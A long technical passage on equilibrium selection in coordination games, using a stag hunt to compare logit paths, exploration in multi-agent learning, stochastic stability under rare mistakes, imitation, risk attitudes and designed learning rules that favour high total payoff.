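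Economists call these rest points logit equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the wider concept, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, and expect others to do the same. They showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as players' errors vanish, and that in almost every game, following the path of logit equilibria from random choice selects a single Nash equilibrium. The game theory software Gambit can trace this path for a given game.

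Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* notes that the path resembles Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, which also moves players gradually from vague expectations to an equilibrium. According to Turocy's abstract, the path ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games, provided the errors satisfy a monotonicity condition. However, Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) show in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* that such paths can end elsewhere.

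In symmetric games like the running one, the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but in asymmetric games it can lead to the other one. Suppose the first hunter loses 1 by leaving (stag, stag) alone and 5 by leaving (hare, hare), while the second loses 16 and 4. The products of these losses are 16 for stag and 20 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. But the second hunter has a lot to gain from stag and leans towards it while choices are still fairly random. At b = 0.3, the only rest point has the first hunter choosing stag 52% of the time and the second 87%. From there the path continues to (stag, stag).

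### Sudden jumps in Q-learning

The same mathematics applies to agents that start at the good equilibrium and explore later. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study a smooth version of Q-learning with logit exploration, which becomes the replicator dynamics without exploration. In one experiment, two agents begin near (stag, stag) in a stag hunt with a tipping point of 0.6. Exploration starts low, rises to a peak and then falls to zero. The agents' probability of stag drops abruptly when the mostly-stag rest point disappears, and it doesn't recover when exploration ends. Agents that never explored would have the same final exploration rate but a different outcome, so the final rate alone doesn't determine where agents settle.

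One agent's exploration alone can cause this. In the running game, a hunter with a sensitivity below about 1.1 chooses stag less than 75% of the time even if its partner always chooses stag, so the partner's best response is hare.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the loss or gain from such an episode, compared with not exploring, can be arbitrarily large. Exploration helps when the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one, because it dislodges agents stuck at the worse one. In a game with ten actions per agent and random payoffs, they started learning near each of the 100 pairs of actions. Before exploration, the runs settled at different local optima. After a cycle of exploration, they all reached the best one.

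They also identify when the result is predictable in two-action games. If each agent needs to be more than 50% sure that its partner will do the same before playing the riskier action, enough exploration by either one leads both to the risk-dominant equilibrium. If only one agent needs that much confidence, the outcome can depend on when and how strongly each explores. This applies to the hunters with losses of 16 and 4 and to the paper's Battle of the Sexes example, where each player prefers a different equilibrium.

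### Initialisation and exploration schedules

An untrained policy usually gives its actions roughly equal probabilities. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a partner who plays each action half the time. In a stag hunt where hare is risk-dominant, a new pair of agents therefore usually starts in the basin of attraction for hare. Rerunning training with new random seeds changes little if every seed starts near 50%, so a hundred runs that all end at hare may be due more to the initialisation than to the game.

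To reach stag by initialisation alone, a developer has to start the pair on the stag side of the boundary, for instance by first training the agents to imitate stag hunting. They don't both need to start above 3/4. If one learns more slowly, its starting point deserves the most care.

Exploration must then stay low enough to keep them there. In the running game, logit agents need a sensitivity above 3.59, and at a sensitivity of 5 a matched pair must start above 0.83 instead of 0.75. The same limit applies to entropy bonuses, which many policy-gradient methods add to the reward to keep choices varied. A bonus weight of 1/b has the same rest points as a sensitivity of b, so a weight above about 0.28 removes the stag equilibrium. Multiplying all the game's rewards by ten would raise the critical weight to 2.8.

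The form of exploration changes these numbers. An epsilon-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one it currently rates highest. If both agents rate stag higher, each hunts stag with probability 1 − ε/2, which is above 3/4 when ε is below 1/2. But ε usually starts at 1, so the agents learn from random play to rate hare higher, and lowering ε then only makes stag rarer. A developer who initializes the agents to rate stag higher would do better to keep ε small from the start.

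## Why do rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium?

In the models so far, a population that starts on the stag side of the boundary stays there because nothing pushes it across. Now suppose every agent has a small chance of making a mistake in each round. Eventually, enough agents will make mistakes at the same time to move the population out of stag's basin, and later enough will do so again to move it back. Over a long enough run, the starting point stops mattering, and the remaining question is how the population divides its time between the equilibria.

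Foster and Young introduced this approach in 1990. Its best-known result is that in two-by-two games, agents spend nearly all their time in the risk-dominant equilibrium as mistakes become rare. Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed this in 1993, as did Young separately in *The Evolution of Conventions*.

### Ten hunters

In a small version of Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, ten agents play the running game with each other repeatedly. Each agent counts how many of the ten, including itself, chose stag in the last round and works out the best response to that mix. Because each agent includes itself in the count, all ten have the same best response. Each agent then plays the best response with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε, independently of the others.

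If s agents chose stag, stag earns 4s/10 on average and hare earns 3, so stag is the best response when s is at least 8. Without mistakes, the population reaches all-stag or all-hare after one round and never leaves.

When agents can make mistakes, the number of stag hunters follows a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Any number from 0 to 10 can follow any other, because any group of agents might err in the same round, so the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the states that another round leaves unchanged. Sandholm explains that, from any start, the chance of finding the chain in a given state approaches that state's stationary probability, and so does the share of time that a single run spends there. A state is stochastically stable if its share of long-run time does not shrink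 to zero as ε goes to zero.

For the ten hunters the shares are easy to work out. Say that the population is at stag when stag is the best response, and at hare otherwise. It leaves stag only if at least three agents err in the same round, which brings the number of stag hunters down to seven or fewer. It leaves hare only if at least eight err in the same round. There are 120 ways to pick three agents out of ten and 45 ways to pick eight, so for small ε the two probabilities are about 120ε³ and 45ε⁸. Over a long run the population must move from stag to hare as often as it moves back, and therefore

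(time at hare) / (time at stag) = (chance of leaving stag) / (chance of leaving hare) ≈ 2.7 × ε⁻⁵.

The table gives the exact values.

| Mistake rate ε | Chance per round of leaving stag | Chance per round of leaving hare | Rounds at hare per round at stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.008% | 4,100 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.00004% | 188,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.011% | 4 in 10¹⁵ | 26 billion |

The exponent is 5 because escaping from hare takes eight mistakes and escaping from stag takes three. Both kinds of escape become rarer as ε falls, but escapes from hare become rarer much faster. The long-run shares depend only on the ratio of the two escape rates.

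The timing of moves changes the numbers a little. If one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its action, Sandholm's formula for two-action games makes all-hare more common than all-stag by a factor of exactly ((1 − ε)/ε)⁵, or 59,049 at ε = 0.1. Mistakes must then accumulate one at a time before other agents correct them, but the numbers of mistakes needed are still three and eight. Sandholm gives a similar example with 100 agents, where the payoff is 3 for stag and 2 for hare, and a revising agent picks the worse action 5% of the time. In the long run, the population spends nearly all its time in states where at least 88 agents hunt hare.

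### The link with risk dominance

The number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium is proportional to the width of its basin. If stag is the best response only when at least 3/4 of the population plays it, about a quarter of the population must err to leave stag and three-quarters must err to leave hare. In any symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant action is the best response when half the population plays it, so more than half must err to leave the risk-dominant equilibrium and less than half to leave the other.

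These counts do not depend on how much the agents earn at each equilibrium. A bonus that depends only on the partner's action leaves best responses unchanged, so giving each agent an extra 100 whenever its partner hunts stag would leave the counts at three and eight.

Larger populations favour the risk-dominant equilibrium more strongly. With 1,000 hunters, leaving stag takes about 250 mistakes and leaving hare about 750, so the exponent grows from 5 to about 500. The escapes also become much rarer, which raises the separate question of how long they take to occur.

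### Agents who remember a sample of the past

Young's agents know less than the ten hunters do. In each round, one player for each role is drawn at random from a large population. Each player sees a random sample of k of the last m rounds and best-responds to how players in the other role behaved in that sample. Young calls an equilibrium a convention once players have repeated it for m rounds in a row. If k is small enough compared with m and nobody makes mistakes, play in coordination games almost surely settles into some convention.

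Random sampling keeps the players from miscoordinating forever, because players who see different samples can respond differently. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, gives a game in which two players who both see the full record can fail to coordinate forever, like the two fictitious-play learners who always switched together.

Once mistakes are possible, the number needed to switch equilibria depends on the sample size, just as it depended on the population size for the ten hunters. Suppose each player in the running game samples ten past rounds. Three mistaken choices of hare by one side are enough to move play from stag to hare, because players on the other side may happen to sample all three and then choose hare as a best response. If several in a row do so, the record contains enough choices of hare for the first side to switch too. Moving from hare to stag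 takes eight mistaken choices of stag.

Since the model has separate roles, it also covers games in which the agents differ. In the earlier example, the first hunter would lose 1 by leaving (stag, stag) alone and 3 by leaving (hare, hare), while the second would lose 10 and 1. The first hunter is easier to move away from stag, and switches when hare makes up more than a quarter of its sample. The second is easier to move away from hare, and switches when stag makes up more than an eleventh. Mistakes need to move only one hunter to break a convention, so leaving stag takes more of them than leaving hare. Stag is therefore stochastically stable. It is also risk-dominant, because the product of the two hunters' losses is 10 for leaving stag and 3 for leaving hare.

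The agreement is general. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of hare at which the two hunters give up on stag. Leaving stag takes the smaller of a₁ and a₂, and leaving hare takes the smaller of 1 − a₁ and 1 − a₂. Stag is harder to leave exactly when a₁ + a₂ > 1, which is the same condition as

a₁ × a₂ > (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂).

For each hunter, a/(1 − a) equals its loss from leaving stag divided by its loss from leaving hare. The inequality is therefore the same as Harsanyi and Selten's comparison of the products of losses, even though the agents here know nothing about each other's payoffs.

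Rare mistakes can select a different equilibrium from the logit path described earlier. In the game where the first hunter's losses are 1 and 5 and the second's are 16 and 4, slowly reducing exploration led the pair to stag. Rare mistakes select hare in that game because the pair can leave stag when mistakes make up a sixth of a sample, but leaving hare requires a fifth.

### Resistance and rooted trees

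With three or more stable states, we have to compare the ways out of each state and also consider where each one leads. Young's general method does this in four steps.

1. Find the states in which the process would settle if nobody made mistakes.
2. For each ordered pair of these states, count the fewest mistakes that can take the process from the first to the second. This number is the resistance of the transition, and the transition's probability is of the order of ε raised to that power.
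3. Pick one state as the root, and draw one arrow out of every other state so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The result is a rooted tree, and its resistance is the sum of the resistances of its arrows.
4. The stochastic potential of a state is the lowest resistance of any tree rooted there. The stochastically stable states are those with the lowest stochastic potential.

(Stochastic potential has nothing to do with the potential function of a game, in spite of the name.)

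The method uses an exact formula for Markov chains: the share of time the chain spends in a state in the long run is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at that state. Each tree contributes the product of the probabilities along its arrows, which is of the order of ε to the power of the tree's resistance. When ε is tiny, the tree with the lowest resistance contributes more than all the others combined.

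With ten hunters there are two stable states, so each root has a single tree with a single arrow. The tree rooted at all-hare is the arrow from all-stag to all-hare, which has resistance 3. The tree rooted at all-stag is the reverse arrow, which has resistance 8. The long-run shares of all-hare and all-stag are therefore in the proportion ε³ to ε⁸, which gives the factor of ε⁻⁵ again.

Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, points out that the 1993 models could replace the harder graph methods of Freidlin and Wentzell with counting mistakes because every mistake in them is equally likely. When some mistakes are more likely than others, the resistance still measures how improbable a transition is but is no longer just the number of mistakes.

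### Radius and coradius

The number of trees grows quickly with the number of stable states. Three states give three trees for each root, and ten give 100 million. Ellison (2000) found a test that often makes the trees unnecessary.

The radius of an equilibrium is the fewest mistakes that can take the process out of its basin. The coradius is the minimum number of mistakes needed to reach the equilibrium from the state that requires the most. If the radius is greater than the coradius, leaving the equilibrium takes more mistakes than reaching it from any other state, and it is the only stochastically stable equilibrium.

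All-hare has a radius of 8. It is hardest to reach from all-stag, where the move takes three mistakes, so its coradius is 3 and it passes the test. All-stag has a radius of 3 and a coradius of 8, so it fails. Failing the test does not by itself rule an equilibrium out, and in some games no equilibrium passes.

Ellison also gives a version that applies more widely. A population that passes through other equilibria on the way can rest at each of them, so the mistakes need not all happen together. The modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate equilibrium from the number of mistakes along the path. Norman states the resulting theorem, which also bounds the expected wait at the order of 1/ε raised to the power of the modified coradius.

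### Young's three-action game

Young used a game with three actions to show that rare mistakes do not always favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one agent's payoffs.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Play B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Play C | 0 | 5 | 8 |

It is a strict equilibrium for everyone to play A, for everyone to play B, or for everyone to play C. Everyone playing C gives the highest payoff. C also risk-dominates A and B in pairwise comparisons. An agent loses 3 by switching to B when everyone else plays C, and 2 by switching to C when everyone else plays B. The corresponding losses for C and A are 8 and 6. Payoff dominance and pairwise risk dominance both favour C, but rare mistakes select B.

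Suppose a large population is at C and a share q of it plays A by mistake. C then earns 8(1 − q), while B earns 5 against both A and C, so B becomes the best response once q is above 3/8. If the mistaken agents played B instead, their share would have to exceed 3/5. Moving from C to B therefore takes the fewest mistakes when agents mistakenly play A, an action that the pairwise comparison of B and C leaves out.

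Nothing similar makes it easier to move from B to C. At B, if a share q mistakenly plays C, then B earns 7 − 2q and C earns 5 + 3q, so C becomes the best response when q is above 2/5. Mistakes towards A only make C worse. Leaving A is easy, since B becomes the best response once more than 1/8 of the population plays B.

| Root | Cheapest tree | Resistance, as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|
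| A | B → C, C → A | 2/5 + 5/6 = 1.233 |
| B | A → B, C → B | 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.5 |
| C | A → B, B → C | 1/8 + 2/5 = 0.525 |

The gap between B and C is small, but it grows in proportion to the population. Among 1,000 agents it is about 25 mistakes, so the odds favour B by a factor of order ε⁻²⁵.

B also passes Ellison's test, with a radius of 2/5 and a coradius of 3/8. C has a radius of 3/8 and an ordinary coradius of 0.525, the share of mistakes needed to reach it from A by way of B. The modified coradius takes into account that the population can rest at B, which reduces the figure for that path to 1/8. But B is then the hardest starting point, at 2/5, which exceeds C's radius, so C still fails.

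For games with more than two actions, Ellison proved that an equilibrium is stochastically stable if it is 1/2-dominant (p-dominant with p = 1/2), which is a stronger condition than pairwise risk dominance. The reasoning resembles the two-action case. Once half the population plays the equilibrium action, everyone else follows, so reaching the equilibrium takes mistakes by at most half the population and leaving it takes mistakes by at least half. C is not 1/2-dominant, because it earns 4 against an even mix of A and C, while B earns 5. B isn't 1/2-dominant either, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

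### Log-linear learning

In all these models, a mistake that lowers an agent's payoff by 3 is as likely as one that lowers it by 1. Blume (1993) studied a rule under which mistakes that lower the payoff more are rarer. *Dynamics in congestion games* (2017) presents this rule partly as a reply to critics' objection that results based on counting mistakes depend heavily on the assumed pattern of errors.

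Under Blume's rule, usually called log-linear learning or logit dynamics, one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its action. The agent makes the logit choice from the previous section, with the same sensitivity b, but responds to the others' latest actions rather than their choice probabilities. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, by Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, treats the rule's stationary distribution as the game's long-term equilibrium concept.

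In a potential game, this distribution gives each combination of actions a long-run share proportional to exp(b × potential). In the running game, the potential is 1 at (stag, stag), 3 at (hare, hare) and 0 at the two mismatches, so at b = 1 the four weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72, e³ ≈ 20.09, 1 and 1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 24.80, gives the shares.

| Sensitivity b | Both hare | Both stag | Mismatched |
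|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 20.3% | 24.6% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.005% | below 0.0001% |

The formula works because it makes moves between combinations balance. When the first hunter plays stag and the second is about to choose, the second picks stag over hare with odds of exp(4b) to exp(3b), or exp(b) to 1. The formula gives the same odds between the long-run shares of (stag, stag) and (stag, hare), whose potentials are 1 and 0, so moves from one combination to the other are exactly as frequent as moves back. The same holds for every pair of combinations that differ in one agent's action, because the potential changes by exactly what that agent gains or loses. The shares therefore stay constant.

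Hare is exp(2b) times as likely as stag, where 2 is the difference in potential. The last row of the table contrasts with the smooth learners of the previous section, who at a sensitivity of 5 stayed at stag indefinitely if they started above 0.83. Those learners respond to average behaviour, so individual slips don't affect them. Under log-linear learning at the same sensitivity, a hunter whose partner hunts stag chooses hare 0.67% of the time. The partner is as likely as the hunter to revise next, and if it does, it almost always switches to hare as well. The probability of a slip away from (hare, hare) is 0.00003%.

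Unlike the two-by-two results, the potential formula holds for any number of agents and actions. As b grows, the process concentrates on the combinations of actions with the highest potential. In a symmetric two-action game, that is the risk-dominant equilibrium. But the formula requires a potential function, and Young's three-action game has none. *Dynamics in near-potential games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) shows that learning in games close to potential games keeps many of the properties it has in potential games.

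### What the theorems cover

The results of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young are narrower than the common summary that evolution, or learning with noise, selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. They apply to games with two agents, two actions each and two strict equilibria, played by agents who best-respond to a population or to a sample of past play and are equally likely to err in every situation. They describe the limit in which mistakes become vanishingly rare and time is unlimited.

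Even in two-by-two games, the number of observations behind each decision matters. Yildiz's *Learning* states the result for symmetric two-by-two games, and introduces the method with just two players who each best-respond to the other's last action. If two hunters behave like this and make mistakes at the same rate ε, neither equilibrium is favoured. Each of the four combinations of actions is played exactly a quarter of the time, however small ε is. Because each hunter responds to a single observation, one mistake upsets (hare, hare) as easily as (stag, stag). Log-linear learning does select hare for a pair of hunters, but only because mistakes at (hare, hare) lose more payoff and are therefore rarer.

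Rounding can also produce a tie. With nine hunters and a hare worth 2.1, the tipping point is 0.525 and hare is risk-dominant. But leaving either equilibrium takes five mistakes, so if all nine choose at once, the population spends half its time at each.

Whether rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium also depends on how agents sample the past. Bokrantz describes a variant of Young's model by Hurkens, in which the same past round can appear in a sample more than once, so one mistake can fill a player's entire sample. A single mistake is then enough to leave either equilibrium, so both are stochastically stable, regardless of which is risk-dominant.

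The selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium depends more on the assumption of equal mistake rates than on any of these details. Norman reports a theorem by Bergin and Lipman that if mistake rates can vary from state to state, some choice of rates will select any given strict equilibrium, including (stag, stag) in the running game. A narrow basin can hold a population for longer than a wide one if mistakes are rare enough inside it. Predicting where a particular group of learning agents will settle therefore requires knowing when they err and in which direction, as well as how often.

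## Do other learning rules select other equilibria?

Rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium if agents err equally often in every situation. But economists usually explain mistakes as experiments. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that agents who already earn the game's highest payoff have little reason to experiment. If hunters err less often when hunting stag than when hunting hare, the long-run outcome can change. It can also change if agents copy each other, like or dislike risk, or react to how much they earn instead of what they could gain by switching.

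### Mistake rates that differ between equilibria

The ten hunters of the previous section leave stag when three of them err in the same round, and leave hare when eight do. Suppose each hunter errs with probability ε when hare is the best response, but only with probability ε^a when stag is, where a is above 1. The chance of leaving hare is still about 45ε⁸ per round, but the chance of leaving stag is now about 120ε^(3a), so

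(time at hare) / (time at stag) ≈ 2.7 × ε^(3a − 8).

If a is above 8/3, the exponent is positive, and the hunters spend nearly all their time at stag as ε goes to zero. With a = 3 and ε = 0.01, they err once in a hundred choices at hare and once in a million at stag. They then spend about 37 rounds at stag for every round at hare.

Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers any learning process with finitely many states and almost any way mistakes could disturb it. A suitable choice of mistake rates that shrink to zero can select either equilibrium or produce any split of long-run time between the two. So adding mistakes narrows the prediction only if something restricts how the rates differ between states.

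One such restriction keeps the rates in a fixed proportion. If hunters always err 1,000 times less often at stag than at hare, the exponent is still −5, and hare is still the only stochastically stable equilibrium. But the ratio of hare time to stag time is a billion times smaller, so the hunters spend more time at hare than at stag only when ε is below about 2%. At ε = 0.05 they spend about 100 rounds at stag for every round at hare. The equilibrium selected in the limit can therefore differ from the one where agents that explore several per cent of the time spend most of their rounds.

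Mistake rates can also depend on history. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Blume in which the mistake rate in a state falls quickly as agents visit it more. States that agents visit often in the early rounds then become hard to leave, and again several long-run outcomes are possible.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Bergin and Lipman concluded that a prediction needs a model of why mistakes happen. Log-linear learning, for example, makes the natural assumption that agents make a mistake less often when it loses them more payoff. *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) compares three standard rules. In each, the probability of a mistake that lowers the agent's payoff by L shrinks roughly like exp(−w(L)/η) as the noise level η goes to zero. The function w(L) is 1 if all mistakes are equally likely, L under logit choice, and L²/2 under probit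 choice, where agents judge payoffs with normally distributed errors.

When the members of a large population revise their actions one at a time, the difficulty of leaving an equilibrium is the sum of w over all the mistakes needed to reach the tipping point. The first agent to make a mistake loses 1 at all-stag and 3 at all-hare, and the loss from each further mistake falls steadily to zero as the population approaches the tipping point. The table gives these sums for the running game, divided by the population size.

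| Mistakes | Leaving stag | Leaving hare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Logit | 1/8 | 9/8 | 9 |
| Probit | 1/24 | 27/24 | 27 |

Mistakes that are less likely when they lose more payoff favour hare even more strongly than equally likely mistakes do. In any symmetric two-action game, the equilibrium with the wider basin is also the one where a mistake loses more, so both properties favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Maruta (2002) and Blume (2003) found more generally that the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected when the probability of a mistake depends only on the payoff difference.

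van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, let agents choose how careful to be. According to *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), agents in this model trade off the payoff they would lose against the cost of controlling their behaviour, and they make fewer mistakes in the risk-dominant equilibrium. The 2005 paper argues that the control costs are not essential, and that the result holds because the agents look at payoff losses when they choose their mistake rates.

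This is the opposite of what Bergin and Lipman's contented agents do. A hunter at (stag, stag) has the highest payoff in the game, but it has less to lose from an experiment than a hunter at (hare, hare). It therefore experiments less at stag than at hare if it responds to its payoff, and more if it responds to what it could lose.

### Copying the highest earner

Robson and Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that imitation can favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium if agents meet at random and judge actions by what they happened to earn. Suppose the ten hunters form five random pairs each round. Each hunter then copies whoever earned the most, except that with probability ε they err.

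When everyone hunts hare, each hunter earns 3. If two hunters choose stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 4 each and everyone copies them, so two mistakes can move the population from hare to stag. Moving it from stag to hare requires at least five mistakes, because even one remaining pair of stag hunters earns more than any hare hunter. Hare takes over only if every remaining stag hunter meets a hare hunter.

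For small ε, the chance of leaving hare is about 5ε² per round and the chance of leaving stag is about 32ε⁵. At ε = 0.01, the population leaves hare about once in 2,000 rounds. At the same mistake rate, the best-responding hunters had a 4 in 10¹⁵ chance of leaving hare per round.

This result requires random pairing. If every hunter meets all nine others before anyone copies, two stag hunters each earn only 4/9 on average, and it again takes three mistakes to leave stag and eight to leave hare. With random pairing, the result also holds if hunters copy the action with the higher average payoff rather than one lucky individual. Two mistakes can still be enough to leave hare, while leaving stag takes mistakes by about a fifth of a large population.

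### Muddling

*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) models agents who imitate others rather than look for a best response. Now and then, an agent compares its recent average payoff, plus a random personal shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the total falls short, the agent abandons its action and copies a randomly chosen member of the population. Occasionally it mistakenly adopts the action that member is not using.

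Which equilibrium this rule selects depends on how often dissatisfied agents give up. Suppose hunters aspire to 3.5, and shocks make a hunter who earns 3 give up 88% of the time when it reviews its action, and one who earns 4 give up 12% of the time. Near all-hare, a stag hunter earns almost nothing and nearly always gives up, but the hare hunters around it give up almost as often, so a few stag hunters can spread by chance. Near all-stag, hare hunters give up about seven times as often as stag hunters, which makes it much harder for hare to spread.

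In a large population with very rare copying errors, the selected equilibrium depends on the product of the ratios of the two giving-up probabilities at every possible mix of stag and hare hunters. When hunters aspire to 3.5, the product favours stag. When they aspire to 2 with the same shocks, those who earn 3 give up only 2% of the time, and the product favours hare.

Binmore and Samuelson give conditions for each outcome. They also find that the population can move between equilibria faster than in best-response models, because one copying error can start a move that noisy learning then completes. When they let different versions of the rule compete, the surviving versions select the risk-dominant equilibrium only under some conditions.

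### Attitudes to risk

All the agents so far have treated a gamble as worth its average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average with

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × payoff)).

An agent with a positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs and is risk-seeking, while one with a negative β gives extra weight to low payoffs and is risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the formula returns the ordinary average. The payoff for hare is always 3, so β affects only how an agent values stag. Hunting stag is worthwhile if the other agent hunts stag with probability at least (e^(3β) − 1)/(e^(4β) − 1).

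| β | Value of stag when the other is equally likely to do either | Probability of stag needed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.61 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.36 |

The exact result is for a symmetric two-action coordination game in one population, where one randomly chosen agent revises at a time. The maximin equilibrium is the one whose action has the better worst case, which is hare in the running game. If the payoff-dominant and maximin equilibria differ, each mistake rule has a single critical value of β. For any fixed β, once the population is large enough, the only stochastically stable equilibrium is the payoff-dominant one if β is above the critical value and the maximin one if β is below it. The population may need to be very large if β is close to the critical value.

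In the running game, the critical value of β is about 0.61 when all mistakes are equally likely and about 0.90 under logit choice. These are strong preferences, since a hunter with β = 0.61 would be indifferent between a sure 3 and a coin flip between 4 and nothing. The critical values depend on the payoff units, so multiplying all payoffs by ten divides both values by ten.

Risk aversion can stop learners from cooperating where ordinary learners would. If a hare is worth 1 instead of 3, stag is risk-dominant and ordinary learners select it. In the same game, if mistakes are equally likely, hunters select hare when they are more risk-averse than the critical value of about −0.61.

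If the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, risk attitudes do not affect which equilibrium is selected. Earlier, Sawa and Wu studied reference-dependent preferences, and Nax and Newton studied risk attitudes. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, both pairs examined when risk dominance still predicts the outcome, particularly when the risk-dominant equilibrium is also payoff-dominant or maximin.

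Similar results hold with more than two actions for very risk-seeking and very risk-averse agents when all mistakes are equally likely. Each result requires an equilibrium that meets a stronger version of payoff dominance or of the maximin condition. The general case is still open for two separate populations under logit choice.

### A rule built to maximise total payoff

The rules above were mostly meant to describe people or animals. Engineers can choose the learning rule, but their agents may have very little information. In a wind farm, for example, each turbine slows the wind for those behind it in ways that nobody can model precisely. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) presents a rule for this case that is completely uncoupled, meaning that each agent uses only its own past actions and payoffs.

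The designer scales all payoffs to between 0 and 1. Each agent remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and is either content or discontent. The parameter ε is small, and c is a constant larger than the number of agents, n.

1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that it tries a random other action with probability ε^c.
2. If its action and payoff both match the benchmarks, it stays content. Otherwise, the new action and payoff become its benchmarks. It stays content with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is the new payoff, and otherwise becomes discontent.
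3. A discontent agent picks an action at random each round. It becomes content with what it has just done with probability ε^(1 − u), so it settles more readily on a high payoff.

Marden and colleagues prove that, as ε goes to zero, the only stochastically stable states are those in which all agents are content and their total payoff is as high as possible. The proof uses the rooted trees of the previous section. Every settled combination of actions is about equally hard to leave, because a single experiment, with a probability of order ε^c, can make everyone discontent. To settle again, all n agents must become content. The product of their probabilities of doing so is ε^(n − W), where W is their total payoff, so the combination with the highest total is the easiest to enter.

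A learning rule can select an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In one prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 1/2 if they cooperate and 1/3 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 2/3 and its partner nothing. The rule selects mutual cooperation because it gives the highest total payoff, 1 rather than 2/3. A player who then tries defecting earns more, but it and its partner each still become discontent with high probability.

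The theorem requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that whatever actions the players are taking, every group that excludes at least one player can change some excluded player's payoff by changing its own actions. The running game is not interdependent because a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other hunter does. At (hare, hare), an experiment therefore unsettles only the hunter who makes it, who usually searches until it accepts hare again. Working through the trees shows that the rule selects hare.

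If the payoff for hunting hare were 2.9 instead of 3 when the other agent hunts stag, the game would be interdependent and the rule would select stag. This small difference matters because the rule responds to any change in payoff, whatever its size. For the same reason, random noise in the rewards would move agents out of the content state almost every round.

Selection can also be very slow. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is about ε^(−1/3) times as common as each of the other three outcomes. When ε = 0.001, that factor is only 10, so both players would cooperate about three-quarters of the time. At that ε, even with c as low as 2, a content player experiments just once in a million rounds. The constant c has to grow with the number of agents, so with ten agents and ε = 0.1, a content agent experiments less than once in ten billion rounds.

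### Selecting only among equilibria

In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, Pradelski and Young (2010) designed a related rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff if the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium and meets the interdependence condition. A content agent occasionally experiments, and it may keep the new action only if its payoff rises. If its payoff changes when it has not experimented, it waits another round before reacting. After a fall it becomes watchful, and a second low payoff makes it discontent. After a rise it becomes hopeful, and it raises its benchmark if the next payoff is also high.

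This rule destabilises mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player that tries defection earns more and may keep defecting, and its partner becomes discontent after two bad rounds. In a stag hunt that meets the interdependence condition, both rules select stag, because it is an equilibrium and has the highest total payoff.

Pradelski and Young's agents spend a high proportion of their time at the selected equilibrium but do not converge to it. Babichenko proved that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game. Pradelski and Young's rule also compares payoffs between agents, since an agent accepts an action more readily when its payoff is larger. How the designer scales each agent's rewards can therefore affect which equilibrium the rule selects.

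### Games with changing states

In most reinforcement learning problems, an action also changes the situation that the agents face next. Zhang and colleagues extend the earlier rules to games of this kind that last a fixed number of stages. At each stage and in each state, the agents estimate each agent's total payoff from every combination of actions, given their current strategies for later stages. They then apply one of the earlier rules, treating these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game.

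The proof works backwards from the last stage, where the estimates are just the immediate rewards, so the theorem for one-shot games applies. As behaviour there settles into its long-run pattern, the estimates at the previous stage approach fixed values, and the theorem applies to that stage too.

Zhang and colleagues compared two equilibrium selection rules in a two-stage stag hunt. Two hunters had to choose stag at both stages to earn 3.75 each, while hunting hare together earned them 1 each. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning moved towards hare, and Marden, Young and Pao's rule moved towards stag. Both used the same method for estimating later rewards, so the difference came from the selection rule.

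The extension loses a main advantage of completely uncoupled rules, because the agents must observe each other's actions and keep an estimate for every combination of actions. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 combinations in every state. Any condition on the one-shot game, such as interdependence, must also hold at every stage and in every state. Zhang and colleagues do not bound how long their method takes, and they say it needs too much data for practical use.

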